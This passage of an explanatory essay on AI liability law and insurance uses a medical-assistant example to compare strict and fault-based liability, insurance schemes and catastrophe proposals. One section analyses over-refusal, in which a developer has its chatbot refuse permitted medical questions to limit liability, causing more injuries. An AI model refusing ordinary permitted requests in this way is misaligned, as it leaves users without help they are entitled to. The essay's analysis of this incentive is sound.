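This affects whether the developer wants the extra traffic. Suppose each of the additional 100 million answers is worth three cents more to users than it costs to compute, and users pay the full value. Under the fault-based rule, the developer spends two cents per answer on safety and makes an extra $1 million. But those answers also cause $2 million of harm, so society is $1 million worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for that harm too, so it would lose a cent on each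 answer and would not expand.

Shavell gives the example of a taxi company. If careful drivers don't have to pay for the pedestrians they injure, fares are too low and people take too many rides. A court could in theory call the extra rides careless, but it would have to decide how many rides a city should have. A court would find it no easier to decide how many medical questions people should ask a chatbot.

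Strict liability reduces use less effectively when people don't pay for each answer. Shavell notes that liability can raise the price of a lawn mower, but once someone has bought one, it doesn't raise the cost of mowing the lawn again. Similarly, a higher monthly fee for a chatbot may put off some subscribers, but the others can ask as many questions as before unless the developer limits their use.

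### A safeguard that claimants can't use in court

The fault-based rule works well for a filter that would have prevented 60 percent of the injuries, because each claimant can show that it would probably have prevented theirs. The rule works less well for a $1 million safeguard that would have prevented only 30 percent, because no claimant can show this.

If this is the only safeguard available, a strictly liable developer will buy it, because its total cost falls from $5 million to $4.5 million. Under the fault-based rule, the developer saves $1 million by leaving it out and pays no damages, so ten people are injured instead of seven. Shavell's survey makes the general point that a company that knows it will always be below the 50 percent threshold has no motive to reduce the risk. Proportional liability would restore the motive, because leaving out the safeguard would then cost the developer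 $1.5 million in damages.

This weakness could be serious for AI if developers mostly make their systems safer through modest improvements. A claimant could combine several such improvements in one claim, but would first have to find out about them.

### When nobody knows what a court will require

In practice, a developer has to guess which safeguards a court would expect, although the analysis so far has assumed that it knows exactly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal adequately with AI harms, partly because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices.

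Uncertainty about how a jury will rule can lead a developer to spend too much on safety. Suppose the developer already has the filter, and a second one would cost $1.3 million and prevent $1.2 million of the remaining $2 million in harm, so it isn't worth buying. If the developer sees a 70 percent chance that a jury would hold it liable for not buying the second filter, it expects to pay $1.4 million in damages without it. The developer will then buy the second filter if doing so removes that risk.

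Shavell's survey finds that companies tend to take excessive care for this reason, provided that courts' errors are not too widely scattered. When verdicts are close to random, companies can take too little care instead. If juries found against the developer half the time whatever it did, it would expect to pay $2.5 million in damages without the first filter. With the filter, it would expect to pay $1 million in damages plus the filter's $2 million cost, so it would leave the filter out even though it is clearly worth having.

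Juries may also divide the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, recommends *joint and several liability* when more than one careless deployer or user of generative AI contributes to the same injury. Under this rule, the injured person can collect the full damages from any of them. If a jury puts 60 percent of the blame for a $500,000 injury on a hospital and 40 percent on a bankrupt app maker, the hospital pays $500,000 instead of $300,000. The paper argues that the rule would encourage companies to invest in safety but concedes that the cost could slow smaller ones.

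### What users know about the risk

Liability would be less important if people could recognize a dangerous assistant and avoid it. Shavell illustrates this with food poisoning in restaurants. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, a dirty one loses customers and liability is unnecessary. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant gains nothing by being cleaner than its rivals, so some form of liability is needed. A fault-based rule is then enough, because diners still consider the remaining average risk when they decide how often to eat out.

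If diners misjudge even the average risk, only strict liability leads them to buy the right number of meals. The price then includes the expected harm, so their beliefs about the risk no longer matter. Shavell adds that this holds only for losses that money can compensate. Someone who underestimates the chance of dying will still take too much risk.

Users of the medical assistant cannot easily judge its safety from their own experience. A person who asks 1,000 questions a year will get a harmful answer about once in a thousand years. If the assistant were ten times as dangerous, this would still happen only about once a century. Published harm rates could help users who read and trust them, but would not help the cyclist, who never chose an assistant.

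Users can also affect the risk, by checking answers or asking fewer questions. Shavell proves that no liability rule based only on care and harm can give both developers and users the right incentives. Each side would choose the right amount of activity only if it bore the whole loss, and they can't both bear it. This counts somewhat against strict liability, but probably few people would stop checking medical advice because they might be compensated for an injury.

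### Benefits to others, and answers the assistant refuses to give

Strict liability can also discourage useful answers, because a developer may pay for all the harm its answers do but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose each of the extra 100 million answers also saves hospitals two cents by preventing unnecessary visits. Each answer is then worth five cents to society and costs society four, but the developer still earns only three. The developer would expand under the fault-based rule but not under strict liability, even though society would gain from the expansion.

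Something similar may have happened with small aircraft. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) cites a study that found more accidents under strict liability, because sales of new planes fell and people flew older, more dangerous ones. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* adds that a bias against new kinds of risk could discourage products that are safer overall.

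A developer can also avoid liability by having its chatbot refuse to answer. Suppose five million of the assistant's yearly questions are about combining medicines, and the answers to them cause four of the ten injuries. A strictly liable developer that refuses all five million loses $150,000 in revenue, at three cents an answer, and avoids $2 million in damages. But if one in 500,000 of the people it turns away suffers an injury that a good answer would have prevented, the refusals cause ten new injuries. Injuries rise from ten to sixteen a year, while the developer's damages fall from $5 million to $3 million, because people injured after a refusal would rarely have a claim.

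Over-refusal is mainly a problem under strict liability. Under a clear fault-based rule, a developer that takes proper care owes nothing for its remaining errors, so it has no legal reason to refuse. If the standard is unclear, it may refuse as a precaution. Competition discourages over-refusal somewhat, because users notice refusals and can switch to another assistant, but they rarely notice a one-in-a-million error. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, caution against both broad immunity and broad liability, and want the law to encourage specific technical improvements instead.

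### Is product liability worth its cost?

Shavell's 1980 model leaves out the cost of lawsuits. Thirty years later, he and A. Mitchell Polinsky argued that this cost makes product liability hard to justify for many widely sold products. Competition and regulation already make products safer, so the safety benefit of liability is limited to any further improvement it causes. Many victims also have insurance. For every dollar that victims receive, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal expenses.

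Under a test in Shavell's survey that considers only safety, lawsuits are worthwhile if they cost less than the net benefit of the care they bring about. The filter prevents $3 million of harm for $2 million, a net benefit of $1 million. Under strict liability, the four people still injured would collect $2 million. At Polinsky and Shavell's rate, legal expenses would add at least $2 million, which is more than the filter's net benefit, so strict liability fails the test. A fault-based rule passes easily if everyone knows the standard, because the developer buys the filter and the people still injured have no valid claim.

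That comparison makes the fault-based rule look better than it is, since real standards of care are unclear and people would sue anyway. Strict liability claims should also be cheaper to settle, because nobody has to argue about whether the developer took enough care. If legal expenses were below 50 cents per dollar of compensation, strict liability would pass too.

Polinsky and Shavell also reviewed the evidence on accidents. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the accident rate did not fall any faster. Lawsuits over a childhood vaccine rose from about two a year to 217, but the vaccine did not change. A study of cars found no measurable effect of liability on deaths. Its case studies suggested that liability had sometimes hastened safety improvements that other pressures would eventually have produced.

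Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that too few studies exist to support such a broad conclusion, and that planes and vaccines are unusual products. Markets also react slowly. Defective Firestone tires probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the company recalled them. Competition and regulation might work less well without lawsuits, which can alert customers and regulators to such dangers.

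Their best point is that the studies compare strict liability with negligence, so none of them shows how safe products would be if injured customers could not sue at all. The findings also roughly match Shavell's own model, which predicts the same care under both rules when courts set the right standard. The main difference it predicts is in how many flights people take, which a study of accidents per flight would not detect.

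In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reply to their critics that they never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They add that these critics ignore the costs of liability and cite no study showing that it has reduced accidents.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument seems weaker for the medical assistant than for aircraft. Pilots have a strong reason to study a plane's safety record, and regulators inspect planes closely. Users of a chatbot cannot see its rare errors, and the United States has few binding safety rules for chatbots. Polinsky and Shavell themselves think the case for liability is stronger where markets and regulation are weak, and even stronger for strangers such as the cyclist.

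### Why a developer might prefer not to measure

A developer that measures its harm rate creates a record that claimants can use against it. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), it is well established that a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses are admissible to prove what it knew or could have foreseen.

The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in *punitive damages*, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the danger, and the court criticized the company for weighing lives against the cost of a repair. Yet the risk-utility test involves much the same comparison. A developer that writes down this calculation and then decides against a safeguard may face punitive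 damages, even if its arithmetic was sound.

Suppose the developer thinks its harm rate is equally likely to be one or three in a million. A safeguard costing $7 million a year would prevent 60 percent of the harm, or $3 million a year at the lower rate and $9 million at the higher one, so it is worth buying only at the higher rate. Because the developer doesn't know which rate is correct, it expects a benefit of $6 million and doesn't buy the safeguard.

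Under a fault-based rule, claimants would have to prove that the rate was high. Suppose they have a 10 percent chance of doing so without the developer's figures, and would then collect the full $15 million. Leaving aside the cost of the test, the developer's expected yearly costs are:

| Rule | Without measuring | After measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million | $9 million |
| Fault-based rule | $0.75 million | $3.5 million |

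Measuring the rate saves the developer $1 million under strict liability, because it then buys the safeguard only when doing so is worthwhile. Under the fault-based rule, measuring costs the developer an extra $2.75 million, because if it finds a high rate, it has to buy the safeguard or risk having its measurements used against it in court.

Courts can reduce this problem by treating a failure to measure as careless. *Operational Agency* compares AI safety logs to the radios in the tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), and argues that a company with such logs has a duty to act on them. The case also supports a duty to collect the information. The tugs had no working radios and missed a storm warning, and the court held their owner responsible even though few tug companies supplied radios at the time. If courts assumed the higher rate whenever a developer had not measured, the developer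 in the example would have to buy the safeguard for $7 million to avoid liability. Measuring would then save it $3.5 million on average, because half the time it would find that it did not need the safeguard.

Even under strict liability, a developer has some incentive not to measure how often its assistant produces harmful outputs, because claimants can still seek punitive damages and a measured rate may help injured people connect their injuries to the assistant. But companies sometimes act despite the risk of creating evidence against themselves. Polinsky and Shavell note that Ford voluntarily altered the fuel tanks of older Pintos, although this could have looked like an admission of guilt.

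### Models and data on AI developers

Recent economic work has begun to consider AI companies specifically. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The businesses bear the cost of accidents, and both they and the developer can pay for more safety training. The expected accident cost for each unit sold is

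b ÷ nᵝ

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, b reflects how much accidents cost the business, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. A regulator can increase b by raising fines. If β is 1 and the businesses pay for the additional training, a fine four times as large leads them to use twice as much data, which halves the accident rate. It also reduces profits, so companies may adopt AI more slowly.

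The developer may spend too little on safety because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a $5 million improvement would save ten hospitals $1 million each. If the developer can recover only 30 percent of those savings through higher fees, it earns $3 million and does not make the improvement. Tsoy finds that making the developer liable for accidents leads to similar results. This suggests that which company is liable may matter less than how well fees pass the costs and benefits along.

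Tsoy's model contains no data on what companies spend on safety. It also assumes that safety training never makes an AI model less useful, which rules out over-refusal, and it excludes catastrophic risks.

No published study seems to have tested whether a liability rule has changed an AI developer's spending on safety. Evidence from cars, planes and vaccines is decades old and concerns products whose dangers are easier to observe. The new EU Directive may eventually allow a comparison with the United States, but a developer that sells the same model in both places will probably take similar care in each.

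## How insurance and limited assets affect safety

Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm only up to the amount it can pay. A company is *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets and too little insurance to pay for the harm it may cause. Its owners can normally lose no more than their stake in the company, so they lose the same amount whether the harm equals the company's assets or is ten times as large.

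Most developers could afford the medical assistant's ten injuries a year. The problem arises with rare, enormous losses, such as an AI agent shutting down a power grid. Suppose a developer has $1 billion in assets, and its system has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss. The expected loss is $50 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only

p × min(L, A) = 1/1,000 × $1 billion = $1 million a year

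where p is the probability of the loss, L is its size and A is the developer's assets.

Suppose a safeguard costing $3 million a year would cut that probability by 60 percent. It would prevent $30 million of expected harm but save the developer only $600,000, so the developer would go without it. Under strict liability, the safeguard would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $5 billion in assets. Under negligence, $3 billion would be enough, because a developer that takes the required care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Limited assets can therefore weaken strict liability more than negligence, if a court would notice that the safeguard was missing.

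Users and deployers can be judgment-proof too. Weil and colleagues give the example of terrorists who use AI to build a weapon. The terrorists would be liable for the deaths, but courts could seize little from them, which raises the question of whether the developer should pay. National borders can also make it harder for victims to collect compensation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. A patient misinformed by the chatbot has a fairly clear claim against the local company, but that company may have little money. The American developer may have plenty, but the patient's claim against it is uncertain.

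### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. The company reported a bid of over $32 million for its app, brand and AI models in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). About $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the company's intellectual property. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8.

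Lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's financial trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's declaration, which 404 Media first reported. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The declaration also cited legal costs and potential investors' concern over litigation, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). Lawsuits can evidently hurt a company that needs new investment well before a court orders it to pay anything.

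Garcia and the plaintiffs in four other cases had already settled in January with the company, its founders and Google, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The terms are not public. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That period ended about six months before the bankruptcy, so she may well have received her money. It is unclear how much of it was paid by Character.AI, its insurers or Google, which could afford far more.

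Anyone whose claim was still open in October is in a weaker position. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. Injured people are generally paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, and they share what remains with other creditors, though a liability policy may still pay them. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asks to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". If the court agrees, the buyer will generally not be liable for the old injury claims. The sale announcement does not mention those claims, and Bot Mutiny found nothing about how they would be treated in the October filings it reviewed.

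The case also shows how quickly a developer's assets can shrink. Much of a young AI company's value depends on investors' expectations, which a disaster would probably destroy. If the $1 billion developer were worth only $50 million after the accident, its expected payment would fall from $1 million a year to $50,000.

It is harder to say whether limited assets made Character.AI less careful. In the fall of 2025, while losing money and facing lawsuits, the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Forty state attorneys general objected in the bankruptcy case that such restrictions are voluntary and a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

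### When insurance weakens care

Insurance helps victims when a developer could not otherwise pay them, but it can also make the developer less careful because someone else pays for the harm. This effect of insurance is called *moral hazard*.

A strictly liable developer without insurance would buy the medical assistant's $2 million filter, which prevents six injuries a year, or $3 million of harm. If an insurer pays every claim and charges the same premium with or without the filter, the developer saves nothing by buying it. Other policy terms give the developer a stronger reason to buy:

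| Terms of the policy | What the filter saves the developer each year | Does it buy the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Full cover, fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| $1 million deductible per year, fixed premium | About $55,000 | No |
| $100,000 deductible per injury, fixed premium | $600,000 | No |
| $400,000 deductible per injury, fixed premium | $2.4 million | Yes |
| Full cover, premium equal to expected loss | $3 million | Yes |

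The yearly deductible gives the developer almost no incentive to use the filter, because two injuries exhaust it and nearly every year has at least two even with the filter. A deductible of $400,000 per injury does provide an incentive, but it leaves the developer with little insurance. A premium that falls with the expected loss is much better, since the developer keeps its coverage and still gains from the filter.

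That requires the insurer to know that the filter exists and roughly how well it works. Moral hazard remains for precautions the insurer cannot see, such as how carefully the developer's staff check training data.

Insurance can instead make a judgment-proof developer more careful. An insurer that covers losses up to $10 billion has reason to worry about losses far above the developer's own $1 billion in assets. However, the expected cost of that cover is $10 million a year, and the developer expects to pay only $1 million a year without it. Few such developers would buy the policy voluntarily, which is the main economic argument for requiring them to.

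### Audits and conditions of cover

Insurers can also require safety measures directly. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require regular tests and red teaming while a policy is in force, and help customers fix the problems these uncover. Before settling a major claim, an insurer could require a technical report on what went wrong. Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers work with AI model suppliers to monitor whether customers keep their controls in place. For the medical assistant, this monitoring could reveal that someone had switched off the filter to save money.

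Such oversight has worked before. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. The Closed Claims Project pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to improve medical practice. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to reduce deaths sharply while making insurance easier to get.

Lamp certification and malpractice review are hard to apply as precedents for AI. A certified lamp stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a developer may change a language model several times a year. Malpractice reviewers also had files on many past injuries, whereas AI insurers have very few claims to study.

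Insurers may not yet be monitoring their customers' AI risk closely. In one survey of Lloyd's underwriters, nearly half thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest modern test. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, argues that multi-factor authentication (a password plus a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) became standard because insurers were nervous about cyberattacks. Insurers pushed hardest around 2020 and 2021, when claims for ransomware (attacks that lock a company's files until it pays) rose sharply and many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication.

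This requirement was unusually easy to impose because multi-factor authentication is cheap and stops a common kind of attack, and customers can easily say whether they have it. For much of the cyber insurance market's earlier history, insurers relied on questionnaires and competed on price. A 2021 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had done less to improve security than policymakers and businesses might hope.

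Customers can also give false answers on a questionnaire. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy after a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had said that it used multi-factor authentication, but according to Travelers it protected only its firewall that way. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. Enforcing a safety condition after a harm may deter other customers from violating it, but it can leave the people already harmed with nobody to pay them. If the medical assistant's developer had misdescribed its filter, the man with the two medicines could lose his best source of compensation.

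Legal scholars disagree about how much insurers can improve safety. Ben-Shahar and Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments, because they have data and lose money when they misjudge a risk. Abraham and Schwarcz answered in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often have too little reason to try. For example, if an insurer spent $1 million measuring the harm rate of a popular model and its findings leaked, every rival that insured users of that model would benefit.

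Policy limits also weaken insurers' incentive to prevent very large losses. An insurer pays nothing above its limit, just as a judgment-proof developer pays nothing beyond its assets. With a limit of $300 million, about what OpenAI had reportedly bought for emerging AI risks, the $3 million safeguard would save the insurer only $180,000 a year. Insurers therefore have good reason to require an output filter that prevents frequent, moderate claims, but much less reason to try to prevent the worst accidents.

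Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament quoted by Riedenstein, adds that relying on insurers could hurt Europe's small companies, which mostly use AI systems built by others. If cover becomes too expensive or disappears, they may stop using AI. That would reduce AI accidents without making any system safer.

### Paying twice to insure the same injury

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that using insurance to spread the cost of injuries under strict liability is much more expensive than usually assumed. Many injured people already have their own cover, such as health insurance. When a developer's liability insurer pays for the same medical bills, users have bought protection twice, once in their health premiums and again in the price of the AI product.

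He mainly argues against strict enterprise liability, which would greatly increase the number of injuries that companies have to insure. He accepts that it might make products safer than a negligence rule does, because victims struggle to prove fault. But it leaves potential victims worse off if the safety gain is smaller than the added cost of insurance.

In the medical assistant example, the cost of duplicate insurance can cancel the filter's benefit. Suppose victims can never prove fault, so only strict liability leads the developer to buy the filter. The filter's net benefit is $1 million a year. The developer must also insure the four remaining injuries, which cost $2 million. If the victims' own insurance already covers $200,000 of each $500,000 loss, $800,000 of that cover is duplicated. With expenses of 25 cents per dollar, the duplicated cover costs users $1 million, as much as the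 filter's net benefit. This calculation somewhat overstates the problem because it treats the duplicate payments as worthless, although the four injured people receive them.

One answer from supporters of strict liability is *subrogation*, a health insurer's right to recover what it paid from whoever caused the injury. If the man's health insurer takes back $200,000 of his damages, he receives compensation only once, and competition should lower health premiums by roughly what the insurers recover. Users would still pay for moving money between insurers, which often involves lawyers on both sides. American law gives Medicare a strong right to repayment, but some states restrict private insurers' rights, so subrogation solves only part of the problem.

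Another answer is that the two kinds of insurance cover different losses. Health insurance pays medical bills but not compensation for pain, and it usually doesn't replace lost earnings. Some people have no health insurance at all. The cyclist doesn't buy the assistant, so she gains protection without paying its higher price. Logue's argument for enterprise liability also applies here, because health insurers don't charge people more for using a dangerous assistant and so give developers little reason to make it safer.

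Geistfeld's objection seems strongest for common injuries to people with good health insurance, in places where subrogation works poorly. It is weaker for a $50 billion disaster, which could exhaust many victims' own insurance. For losses that large, it matters more whether anyone can pay at all.

### Proposals for the largest losses

Weil and colleagues warn that AI disasters could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Trout and colleagues think the worst risks will need new institutions. The table applies the main proposals to the $1 billion developer and its possible $50 billion accident. It shows how much victims could collect and how much the $3 million safeguard would save the developer each year. Where the table lists $10 billion of insurance or bonds, it assumes the law limits the developer's liability to that amount. The figures leave out insurers' expenses and profits.

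| Arrangement | Who pays after the accident | Money for victims | Yearly saving to the developer from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | Developer | $1 billion | $0.6 million |
| Punitive damages after smaller accidents | Developer | $1 billion | $30 million |
| Mandatory insurance of $10 billion | Insurers | $10 billion | $6 million if the premium reflects risk, otherwise nothing |
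| Mutual of ten such developers | All ten members | $10 billion | $0.6 million, plus $5.4 million for the other members |
| Catastrophe bond of $10 billion | Investors | $10 billion | Up to $6 million |
| Government backstop without a fee | Developer, then taxpayers | $50 billion | $0.6 million |
| Government backstop with a risk-based fee | Developer, then the government | $50 billion | $30 million |

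**Punitive damages.** In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. When a system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. Suppose the flaw that could cause the $50 billion loss also causes a small accident once every ten years. The developer would otherwise avoid paying $49 million of the expected loss each year, so the court would charge it $490 million per small accident. On average, the developer would then pay the full expected loss of $50 million a year.

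The proposal depends on small accidents that give warning of large ones. If the small accidents came only once a century, the award would have to be $4.9 billion, which the developer could not pay. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, which is probably the main objection. The Supreme Court has held that punitive damages above nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, and a $490 million award would be 49 times the compensation for a $10 million accident. A developer facing such an award would have a strong reason to hide its near misses.

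**Mandatory insurance.** Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes liability rules modeled on those for nuclear power. For events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, the developer would be strictly liable up to a fixed limit and would have to carry insurance, and nobody else would be liable. Trout expects insurers to study the risk, monitor developers and press for stricter regulation, as they have done for nuclear plants.

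American reactor owners buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident exceeds that cover, each owner must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. A similar scheme for AI would make developers pay through their premiums, and victims or taxpayers would bear losses above the limit. Developers would take more care if their premiums reflected their individual risk. The main objection is that no insurer may be willing to sell enough cover. A $10 billion requirement would then amount to a ban, and a $300 million requirement would barely affect care. Trout and colleagues think insurers could provide billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030, but only if they cooperate on data, standards and testing. Making the developer exclusively liable would also give deployers less reason to be careful.

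A **developers' mutual** would be an insurer owned by the developers it covers. Ten developers that each pledged $1 billion could pay victims ten times as much as one could. But most of the benefit of each developer's safeguard would go to the other members, so no developer would buy one on its own. The mutual would have to charge riskier members more or require the safeguard for membership. It would have good reason to, because each $3 million safeguard would save the members a combined $6 million a year.

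The members would understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer. But they would also be competitors, reluctant to show one another their systems, and antitrust law might limit what they could share. A more basic problem is that there are only a few leading developers, and a weakness common to their models could cause several accidents at once.

Investors in a **catastrophe bond** put money into a fund and receive interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. The developer or its insurer pays the interest. Insurers have long used these bonds for hurricanes and have sold some for cyberattacks since 2023. Because the money is already in the fund, it remains available if the developer goes bankrupt.

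How much a catastrophe bond encourages a developer to take care depends on whether investors notice a safeguard and accept less interest because of it. They could rely on a specialist's assessment, but they would have even less contact with the developer's engineers than an insurer has. The main objection is that nobody has a measurement for an AI disaster comparable to the wind speed that can trigger a hurricane bond. Investors might also demand a high return, since an accident large enough to trigger the bond could reduce the value of their other investments.

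The case for government backstops comes partly from terrorism insurance. After September 11, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which Trout and colleagues say froze construction and grounded aircraft. In 2002, Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from large attacks. Trout and colleagues warn that if insurers withdrew as suddenly after an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage, the lost economic output could reach several trillion dollars.

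A free backstop would compensate victims but give the developer no more reason to prevent accidents. Tran questions whether governments should use public resources to underwrite private technological risk, especially when the technology, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good. National programs may also leave out victims in other countries.

Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), answers part of this objection by proposing that the government charge developers a fee based on their risk. In the example, the fee would be $49 million a year to cover the $49 billion the developer could not pay, and it would fall by $29.4 million if the developer bought the safeguard. Trout proposes setting the fee by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, with a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. If their estimates of the yearly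 risk ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the fee could be anywhere from $4.9 million to $490 million.
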